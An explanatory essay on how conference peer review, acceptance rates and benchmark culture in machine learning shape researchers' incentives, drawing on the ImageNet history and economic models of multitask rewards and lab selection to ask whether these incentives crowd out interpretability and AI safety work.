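# Academic incentives in machine learning: benchmark scores, research on model internals, and attention to AI safety

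## How is a machine learning researcher's work judged?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in universities and companies publish mainly at annual conferences. A paper in the proceedings of a leading conference is the final publication, as a journal article is in most sciences, where a conference talk is a minor event. The three most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Subfields such as computer vision and language processing have their own large conferences.

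Some machine learning researchers publish in journals, but even they want to present their work at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal papers for presentation at its December meeting to give them more visibility. Its main track had accepted 5,290 papers the year before.

### One paper, from idea to citation

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a small change in how a model trains will make it better at recognising objects in photographs. To test this, she needs a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A famous example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually scored by the share of pictures a model labels correctly. The best score reported so far is called the state of the art, or SOTA. If that is 90.0% and her model reaches 90.4%, she has a new state of the art and a good start on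 a paper.

A researcher writes up her result and posts it on arXiv, a free public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been reviewed. Other researchers can read it, cite it and build on it months before any conference decides whether to accept it. She also submits an anonymous version to a conference for peer review, in which other researchers assess the paper before the conference accepts or rejects it.

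Under the NeurIPS 2026 schedule, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read papers and write reviews. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to respond in a rebuttal. Authors and reviewers then had a week to discuss the paper, followed by another week of discussion without the authors. The area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then wrote a summary and a recommendation, and decisions came on 24 September. NeurIPS treats an author's family, doctoral advisers and co-authors from the last three years as having a conflict of interest.

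Anonymity helps protect reviewers from outside pressure. During the discussion period at ICLR (2026), a malicious user scraped and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and gave each paper a new area chair.

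Reviewers' scores alone do not decide whether a paper is accepted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes papers that were accepted because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers, and highly rated papers that were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw the reviewers had missed. It also reports that some reviewers had begun to raise their scores just to end the back-and-forth with the authors, then stay silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair.

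If the student's paper is accepted, she will most likely present it as a poster. ICML had only 120 oral presentations in 2025, among more than 3,000 papers. After that, her work is measured by citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. Preprints collect citations too, so a paper can become influential without passing review, though relying on this is risky for someone who needs a job.

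### What a paper is worth to its author

Strong applicants to leading doctoral programs often have a conference paper already. Company laboratories commonly ask for publications at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in advertisements for research posts. When a university decides whether to give an assistant professor tenure (a permanent post), its committee reads letters from outside experts and looks at the candidate's publications and citation counts. Grant panels also look at applicants' publications for signs that they can do the proposed work.

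It is harder to establish how much the number of papers alone matters. In *In Defense of the Paper*, Lockwood (2021) argues that it counts for nearly everything. He says funding and promotion reward the number of papers at major conferences because anyone can count papers and nobody can measure their quality objectively. He lists about five major conferences a year at which researchers are under pressure to publish. He argues that a rational researcher with enough results for one good paper splits them into two weaker papers and sends these to two venues. He also treats it as common knowledge that a state-of-the-art score helps an empirical paper get through review. His is a single-author workshop paper that argues from experience in the field and contains no data on hiring or promotion.

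Conference organisers see the behaviour he describes. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme, and said that generative AI tools have made the problem worse. This confirms that researchers slice their work this way, but not that promotion committees cause it.

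A dispute in March 2026 offers rare direct evidence that an institution counts conference papers in its evaluations. NeurIPS had published a rule that barred submissions from institutions under United States sanctions, and Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. According to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative research outputs in its evaluations, which would matter only if such papers ordinarily counted. The association also stopped taking applications for funding to attend the conference.

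### How many papers get in

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

ICML (2025) gives the number of accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27% on its fact sheet. The submission count, which excludes papers the organisers rejected without review, comes from the official decision email, which an author copied into the discussion thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*. The 2026 acceptance rate is calculated from the numbers of submissions and acceptances listed by ICML (2026).

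ICLR's 27.4% acceptance rate is a share of all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision. The lower rate is probably the better guide to a submission's prospects, because a withdrawal after bad reviews is a failure from the author's point of view.

Submissions to NeurIPS and ICML have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. According to the same discussion thread, ICML received 1,037 in 2015, so its 2026 total is about 24 times larger. Over those eleven years, ICML's acceptance rate stayed between about 21% and 28%. The NeurIPS chairs deny that they filled a fixed number of places in 2025, and say they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

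Competent reviewers are hard to find at this scale. NeurIPS used 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and it had to recruit more of its area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role. The conference's chairs say that growth makes review noisier, partly because submissions on new topics increase faster than the number of experienced reviewers.

### How much depends on the draw

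NeurIPS has twice measured how inconsistent its reviewing decisions are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewing committee in two and had both halves decide independently on about a tenth of the submissions. One half rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

The acceptance rate was about 22.5%, so if both committees had chosen papers at random, the second would have rejected about 77.5% of the papers the first accepted. With perfect agreement, it would have rejected none of them. The real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but their result was closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

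In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger conference, again with about a tenth of the submissions. The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. This figure can't be compared directly with the 57% from 2014, because it is a share of all the duplicated papers, while the 57% is a share of the accepted ones. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 23, then each rejects 11 or 12 of the other's 25 choices, which is nearly half. If both chose at random at that acceptance rate, they would disagree on an average of 37.5 papers in 100 (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and each would reject three quarters of the other's choices. Beygelzimer and her colleagues concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS ran its review again, much as in 2014. The conference had grown several times over since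 then, but its decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary.

Reviews can be informative even when committees disagree. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citations seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers, which they traced to the venues that eventually published them. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that the field should rely less on top conference papers when judging individual researchers.

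Noise of this size changes researchers' incentives. ICML warns that noisy scores can encourage them to submit more borderline papers in the hope that the variance will work in their favour. If a borderline paper had an independent one-in-four chance at each conference, submitting it to up to three would get it accepted with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Real chances are not independent, since a bad paper stays bad, but the calculation is plausible for papers near the acceptance threshold.

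Noisy review may also favour contributions that are quick to check, though this is an inference, not a finding from a study of real conferences. Noise alone would affect every sort of paper equally, so the bias would have to come from how reviewers behave when they are short of time. At ICLR in 2026, the average reviewer wrote about four reviews. It takes a minute to read a table in which the new method has the highest number. Checking an explanation of why a network behaves as it does may take a day and still leave the reviewer unsure, so a tired reviewer could reasonably rely on the table.

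*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which authors choose between safe work, which is aimed at acceptance, and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and "proxy" assessment, which relies on easily checked signals of merit. An author's advantage from choosing safe work is α + β*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. If α is negative and α + β is positive, exploratory work is the better choice when every review is careful, and safe work is better when every review is a proxy review. The switch comes at *y* = −α/β, so with α = −1 and β = 2 (values chosen here only for illustration) it comes when half of the reviews are proxy reviews. Similarly, a reviewer's advantage from proxy assessment is γ + κ*x*, where *x* is the share of authors who choose safe work. As that share rises, the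 reviewing load grows and proxy assessment becomes more attractive.

When both conditions change sign in this way, the community can settle into either of two stable states. In the bad one, an author who is alone in exploring gets little for it, and a reviewer who is alone in reading carefully just works harder. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism and did not fit it to conference data, so the inference is coherent but may not be true.

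Lockwood, however, complains that reviewers expect mathematics, and that authors therefore pad their papers with proofs that do not apply to the method they actually use. Proofs are slow to check, so if this padding works, papers benefit from looking rigorous at a glance rather than from being quick to check, though the two overlap.

### Two claims about what this system does

The first claim is that these rewards favour benchmark scores over explanation. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, would then lose out. A researcher might find, for example, that a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow behind the animal. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal features and computations that cause the behaviour, such as the part of the network that responds to snow. Neither finding necessarily raises a benchmark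 score. According to this claim, if reviewers and hiring committees want higher scores, ambitious researchers will produce those and leave explanation for later.

FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, an article in the French trade press, reports that the conference now distinguishes several kinds of contribution, including theory, exploratory concepts and negative results. Reviewers may still dislike papers in these categories, but the change is some evidence that the organisers recognise more than higher benchmark scores.

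The second claim is that social norms against discussing existential risk from AI have limited which safety research people do and who is willing to raise concerns in public. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, such as designing a test for whether a model will help a user make a dangerous pathogen. Writers define the field differently, and counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition. Part of the field deals with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control from people, that would qualify even if everyone survived.

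Both claims are about causes, and in both cases other causes are possible. Explanations of how models work may be scarce because they are hard to produce, or because companies pay for better models. A researcher may keep quiet about extinction because she fears her colleagues' opinions, or because she thinks the idea is wrong, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. The second claim is harder to test, since no conference has a written rule against the subject and the evidence has to come largely from what researchers say about themselves and each other.

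## How did benchmark scores become the test of a good paper?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers had no agreed way to tell whether one approach was better than another. Some wrote programs that reasoned by formal logic, others imitated human problem-solving, and a few built networks of artificial neurons. They mostly demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles. Their main American funder, the military research agency now called DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), gave a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, describes programme managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. They judged a project partly by how nervous the speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted.

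### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

Research on language lost its funding early. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up by the US National Academy of Sciences and chaired by the Bell Labs executive John Pierce, reported on machine translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and advised the government to fund computational linguistics instead (Hirst, 2013). Liberman, in a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, says the report persuaded the government to stop funding translation research, and that the report's support for basic research is less well known.

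Pierce was harsher about speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, where he compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline" or extracting gold from the sea. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

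In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund speech recognition without trusting anyone's promises. DARPA would choose the task and give every team the same recordings with correct transcripts. The teams would use these to build their systems, then run them on recordings they had never heard, and the organisers would score each system by the share of words it got right. The test recordings had to be new because a system can get a perfect score on examples it has already seen by storing the answers. The winner would receive the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. This approach became known as the common task framework.

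Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to estimate which words most likely produced a sound. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won easily. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The linguists could see from the results that their side had lost, even if they had not changed their minds about language.

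*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces many principles of the shared test to a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition by Bill Highleyman, who mailed his data to other researchers. DARPA did not invent the practice, but it had the money and authority to make it normal. Sharing data also became easier. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. The Linguistic Data Consortium followed in 1992. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), it was founded to remove the shortage of shareable data that was holding up language technology.

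Conferences then began to host contests without DARPA. Koch and Peterson conclude that major venues gradually came to require a state-of-the-art score instead of theoretical novelty, though a score alone was not enough for acceptance. Their evidence for this is historical, and they did not measure reviewers' decisions.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The ImageNet Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including 90 dog breeds that the organisers had added to make the task harder. A system got five guesses for each test photograph and needed only one to match the label.

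In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a neural network that beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) where LeNet had about 10,000. Krizhevsky's team could train a network that large because they used graphics chips designed for video games.

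AlexNet's score changed what researchers thought was worth working on. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. In 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to start a research laboratory. That year he, Yoshua Bengio and others also founded ICLR as a conference for deep learning, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

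Other researchers could now earn recognition in the same way. The lowest reported error on the challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the field adopted training techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation because they improved ImageNet scores. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. A researcher with an idea like this did not need a theory of why it worked, and could instead train one network with it and one without, then publish the difference.

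### The case for benchmarks

A shared benchmark makes it easier for a researcher to compare her method with a rival's, because she can look up the rival's score. Without one, she has to rebuild the rival's system, and she has little incentive to build it well.

The score is an average over *n* test examples:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer for example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Researchers use R̂ to estimate the model's average error on all examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound: the model must be independent of the test examples, the examples must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

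ImageNet's test set has about 100,000 images, roughly 100 per category. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error on this set is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the doctoral student's rise from 90.0% to 90.4% is probably a real improvement. On a test of only 1,000 images, the standard error would be almost a full percentage point, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

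Benchmarks also let people agree on which method is better even when they disagree about why. The speech contests of 1987 and 1988 settled an argument that linguists and engineers had failed to settle by debate, and AlexNet did much the same for neural networks. Outsiders also have a chance, because a method can win on its score even if experts find it ugly or unfashionable.

The statistician David Donoho thinks the largest benefit is how quickly researchers can copy what works. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the field's recent speed to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, shared code that anyone can run again, and open challenges with a scoring rule. A researcher can download a winning system, run it within minutes, change one part and post a better score, and others can then do the same with hers.

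Donoho supports this by describing what happens when one ingredient is missing. Without a challenge, researchers have no common goal and their attention scatters. Without shared data, they can't check each other's results. Without shared code, they learn who won but can't build on the winner's work, as happened in the million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009 and some DARPA challenges. He also warns that a winning method can be a set of random tweaks that happened to score well, so other researchers have to examine the code before anyone learns much.

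His evidence is a series of examples and nearly fifty years of experience, with no comparison group. Computing power and investment also grew enormously over the same decade, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from sharing. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and being able to run a rival's code in minutes probably made some difference.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the resulting norm the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks. Under this rule, a researcher largely has to beat the state of the art on a relevant benchmark to justify a new algorithm. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt says the standard complaints about benchmarks are all true, including that they narrow research and invite gaming. But he argues that benchmarks have still driven progress, for reasons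 that researchers are only beginning to understand.

Ben Recht, Hardt's co-author on the textbook, puts it more bluntly in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave that March. He writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation", and adds that he means this as a description, not a complaint. In his account, in a successful paper the author claims that a new method can predict some quantity from some data, and proves it by demonstration. He praises the field for being honest about how far competition drives researchers.

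Recht also points out that the opposite claim, that something can't be predicted, does not work as a paper, because somebody can always change the rules slightly and predict it. In 2017, a sociology contest called the Fragile Families Challenge asked entrants to predict outcomes for teenagers, such as school grades, from surveys of more than 4,200 families. Among the 160 models submitted, the best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that even this does not show that lives are unpredictable, unless researchers can also rule out too small a sample, too little variety among the models and missing information about the families. Authors have to defend a high score much less than a low one, which gives them another reason to look for high scores.

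### Do the results hold on new data?

Statisticians had a serious objection to ImageNet because thousands of researchers used its test set for years, when a test set is supposed to stay hidden. If researchers keep only the changes that raise the score, they will keep some that just happened to suit the test photographs. This form of overfitting would make the models appear to improve while they got no better at recognising anything else.

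In 2019 Recht and colleagues tested this by building a new ImageNet test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the result. ImageNet's creators had collected pictures through web search engines, paid at least ten online workers to label each one, and removed duplicates and pictures on which the workers disagreed. Recht's team followed the same procedure as closely as they could, then ran well-known models, including AlexNet, on the new pictures. The models' makers could not have tuned them to these pictures.

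The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new test set than on the old one, but their ranking stayed the same.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences between their pictures and the originals, which remained despite their efforts to match the procedure. If overfitting had caused the drop, it should have hurt newer models at least as much as older ones, because researchers built the newer models after more years of competition on the same test. Instead, the gap was smaller for the newer, more accurate models.

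Later studies also found stable rankings. Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that 16 models trained on ImageNet ranked in almost the same order on other image tasks. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web, to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. They trained six influential kinds of model on it from scratch, and each improved on its predecessors about as much as it had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, because the scores do not carry over from one dataset to another.

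This is a good answer to the charge that researchers were fooling themselves about which models classified pictures better, but it does not address whether classifying pictures was the right goal. A classifier that relies on snow to recognise wolves would probably keep its rank, because a new test set collected in the same way would also contain many wolves on snow. To find the problem, someone would have to examine how the classifier reaches its answers or test it on a photo of a wolf on grass.

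Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. They adapt a method from psychology, where researchers have long had to justify claims about intelligence based on test scores. A researcher who concludes from an ImageNet score that a model is better at image classification needs evidence that the result holds on other datasets and an argument that the labels and scoring rule capture what image classification is.

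The second part is weaker for ImageNet. Each picture has one official label, but about 20% could reasonably have several. Under the five-guess rule, a system shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", but none for naming two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects that are really in the picture. When experts relabelled the pictures and allowed several correct answers, the differences between models shrank. Some of the later gains may therefore have come from predicting which of several right answers the original workers had chosen.

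Freiesleben and Zezulka still conclude that ImageNet rankings are a reasonable way to track engineering progress in computer vision. They criticize people who treat a score as evidence of more than that.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson call machine learning an "epistemic monoculture", comparing it to farmland planted with a single crop, which can be very productive but has little variety. They searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to machine learning. Work on deep learning began growing rapidly in 2013, while the number of papers on the other approaches stayed about the same, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

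Their explanation is partly about careers. If a prestigious paper requires a state-of-the-art score, the safest project is a small change to the best existing system. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that a researcher with a new kind of model has to compete against systems that others have tuned for years, and may have to rebuild much of the supporting software before the idea gets a fair test. They point to the late 1990s, when researchers moved from neural networks to support vector machines, which had attractive mathematical guarantees and did better on the benchmarks of the time. Benchmarks thus helped to push aside a good idea, although a benchmark also brought it back later, once there was enough data and computing power for neural networks to win.

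Koch and Peterson also write that early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could look good by learning from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these plots. Ease of explanation lost value in the same way. Decision trees, popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, but a table of accuracies doesn't measure that.

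In an award speech at NeurIPS in 2017, Recht and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could make it work without understanding why. LeCun replied that refusing to use methods that work better because nobody has a theory for them yet is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He is right if the aim is a working system, but his reply is less useful to someone trying to understand the system, because their findings may not improve any score.

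Benchmarks can't fully explain the monoculture, and Koch and Peterson don't claim that they do. They say researchers competed on benchmarks from the late 1980s until 2012 while several families of methods flourished side by side. After that, graphics chips and very large datasets became more plentiful. Neural networks could exploit these better than rival methods could, and companies arrived with the money to buy more of both. Koch and Peterson's paper counts show when the field narrowed but not why, and many researchers may have switched to deep learning simply because it worked.

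Donoho doesn't think deep learning had to win. He says that other designs, "more mathematically coherent and explainable" and cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If someone had entered one, he argues, it might have attracted the same investment and led to its own series of improved models. His argument relies on hindsight, and matching AlexNet once is much easier than matching the ten years of progress that followed. But if he is right, the field may have missed a more understandable kind of model partly because nobody entered one in a contest that didn't reward being understandable.

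Koch and Peterson decline to say whether a monoculture is better or worse than a more varied science, but they acknowledge that this one has brought the field closer to its original goal of general artificial intelligence than decades of freer exploration did.

### What changed with language models

Much of the evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from the ImageNet period, when researchers trained their models on the same data and evaluated them on the same test. Companies now train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that text included the test questions or others very like them. Hardt warns that this can distort rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may rank higher if its training prepared it better for the test.

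Language models also do many tasks, so benchmark designers combine many results into one ranking, which can be unstable. Suppose a designer ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average position of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If the designer adds two weaker models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

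The openness that Donoho praised has declined too. Recht notes that OpenAI presented its early language models in papers with fairly standard tests. It released GPT-4 in 2023 with what he calls a press release formatted like a paper, in which it boasted about the model's results on standardised exams. He thinks users and their managers now judge such systems by experience, and that no leaderboard can replace this. Lotfi and colleagues report that by mid-2026 models were close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks, and that researchers usually respond by making new ones. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, to cancel out differences in preparation, but independent researchers can do this only with models whose owners allow it.

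## Why would rewarding scores reduce work on explanation?

Rewarding high benchmark scores can reduce a researcher's work on explanation only if the two kinds of work compete for something, such as her time. The reward doesn't directly reduce what she can earn by explaining how a model works, and in principle she could do both.

Economists have studied the same problem in other jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the test did not measure.

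### One researcher, two tasks

In a simple version of their model, a researcher puts effort *t*₁ into raising scores and effort *t*₂ into explanation. Each unit of effort on scores earns her *b*₁, in money, reputation or job prospects, and each unit on explanation earns her *b*₂. Her total reward is *b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂, and her effort costs her:

½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + *k*·*t*₁·*t*₂

Because of the squares, each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The number *k*, here between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. If *k* is 0, a week spent tuning a model leaves her as fresh for explanation as a week off would. As *k* approaches 1, an extra hour becomes equally hard whichever task she spends it on.

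She adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

*b*₁ = *t*₁ + *k*·*t*₂

*b*₂ = *t*₂ + *k*·*t*₁

The first equation gives *t*₁ = *b*₁ − *k*·*t*₂. Putting that into the second gives *b*₂ = *t*₂ + *k*·*b*₁ − *k*²·*t*₂, and so:

*t*₂ = (*b*₂ − *k*·*b*₁) / (1 − *k*²)

Her effort on explanation therefore falls when the reward for scores rises. With *k* = 0.5, it falls quickly:

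| Reward for scores (*b*₁) | Reward for explanation (*b*₂) | Effort on scores (*t*₁) | Effort on explanation (*t*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |

In this illustrative example, cutting the reward for explanation by 40% cuts effort on explanation by 80%. Raising the reward for scores from 1 to 1.2 then eliminates the remaining effort, even though the reward for explanation doesn't change further. The real values would be very hard to measure.

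The example shows that work on explanation can fall even after the field starts to reward it. With *k* = 0.5, *b*₂ has to rise by half as much as *b*₁ to keep *t*₂ constant. If a conference created a prize for interpretability while companies raised the pay of people who improve models, interpretability work could still decrease. The model doesn't separate academic credit from company money, because *b*₁ includes both.

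### Noisy measures and missing employers

An employer who values two tasks equally may still reward them very differently. If pay depends on a noisy measure, it is partly a lottery, and workers who dislike risk want compensation for that. When the tasks do not compete (*k* = 0), Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the employer's best reward becomes:

*b* = *B* / (1 + *r*·σ²)

Here *B* is what a unit of effort is worth to the employer, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If *B* and *r* are both 1, and σ² is 0.25 for scores and 4 for explanation, the best reward is 0.8 for scores and 0.2 for explanation.

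When the tasks do compete for effort, an employer who cares about the hard-to-measure one has a reason to reward the other less. In the extreme case, if the worker can shift effort freely between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A bonus would lead the builder to hurry at the expense of courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail.

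Machine learning has no single employer who could make that choice. Reviewers, hiring committees, funders and companies each set part of the reward. A university that stopped counting state-of-the-art results would probably put its students at a disadvantage when they applied elsewhere. The formula for *t*₂ still holds, since it only describes how a researcher responds to the rewards she faces. But there is much less reason to expect anyone to set those rewards sensibly.

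Noise would also have to affect incentives differently here, because no one is calculating fair compensation for risk. It probably does so through reviewers who are short of time. If they can't easily tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, getting the explanation right improves a paper's chances of acceptance only a little.

A laboratory director has more control over researchers' work than a conference does. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. A director could follow this advice by hiring some people only to explain models and never judging them on scores, although their next employer might still judge them that way.

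Curiosity also motivates researchers. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this kind of motivation by assuming that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without any bonus. If a researcher enjoys explanation enough to value each unit of it at 0.3, her effective reward for explanation in the last row of the table is 0.9 instead of 0.6, and her effort on it is 0.4 instead of zero. But she is no less sensitive to the reward for scores, and each further rise of 0.1 in that reward still reduces her effort on explanation by about 0.07. Some researchers are curious mainly about how high a score they can get, and their curiosity reduces their work on explanation.

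The assumption I would expect a sceptic to attack is that *k* is positive.

If understanding a model makes it easier to improve, *k* is negative and the two tasks support each other. With *k* = −0.5 and *b*₂ = 0.6, raising *b*₁ from 1 to 1.2 increases effort on explanation from 1.47 to 1.6. The sign of *k* probably depends on the kind of explanation. Working out why training keeps failing helps to raise a score, while tracing how a finished model recognises snow may not. Researchers adopted dropout without a theory of why it worked, so scores can rise without explanation, though an explanation could still have helped.

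### Labs that publish more train more successors

Rewards can change a field even if no researcher changes their behavior in response. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) compares the process to evolution. Labs differ in their habits, students pick up the habits of the lab that trained them, and labs that publish more place more students in jobs where they train others. As a result, the habits that help labs publish more become more common.

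Suppose that half of a field's labs chase scores and half look for explanations. Because scores are rewarded, three students from score labs start their own labs for every two from explanation labs. If students keep the focus of the lab that trained them, more than four fifths of labs will chase scores after four academic generations, though every researcher in them may be sincerely following her own interests. Asking researchers whether they care about scores would therefore not reveal whether rewards had shaped the field.

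Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs testing hypotheses, one in ten of which was true. The labs could publish a new finding only if it was positive. Taking more care reduced false positives but slowed a lab down. At each step one lab closed, and a new one copied the methods of a successful lab with occasional small random changes.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, labs began careful enough to confirm only 5% of the false hypotheses they tested. Under the model's formulas, a lab that took the least possible care, but was just as good at detecting true hypotheses, would confirm 67% of the false ones. It would publish almost nine times as many papers, and 88% of its findings would be wrong. In the simulations, care declined and false findings increased. Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate each other's work and made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for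 a new result. This slowed the decline in care but did not stop it.

They also gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects it averaged 24% and did not improve over the period, despite prominent warnings from 1962 onwards. This fits their argument, though they say the evidence is not conclusive.

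In machine learning, by contrast, ImageNet rankings held up on new photographs, so labs competing for higher scores were not simply publishing false results. The idea of inherited habits still applies, but the model's prediction of rising error may not. Passing habits on to students also seems too slow to explain how quickly deep learning spread after 2012, although Smaldino and McElreath point out that labs can copy a successful rival directly.

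Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one assumption and got a much more hopeful result. In their model, effort also helps a lab choose what to test, by reading the earlier literature or developing a theory. A lab that makes the minimum effort picks hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true. Doubling the effort raises this to 13%, and further effort brings it towards 25%. A lab that reduces its effort therefore tests worse hypotheses and has fewer positive results to publish. In the simulations, effort rose and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate that the labs' methods allowed.

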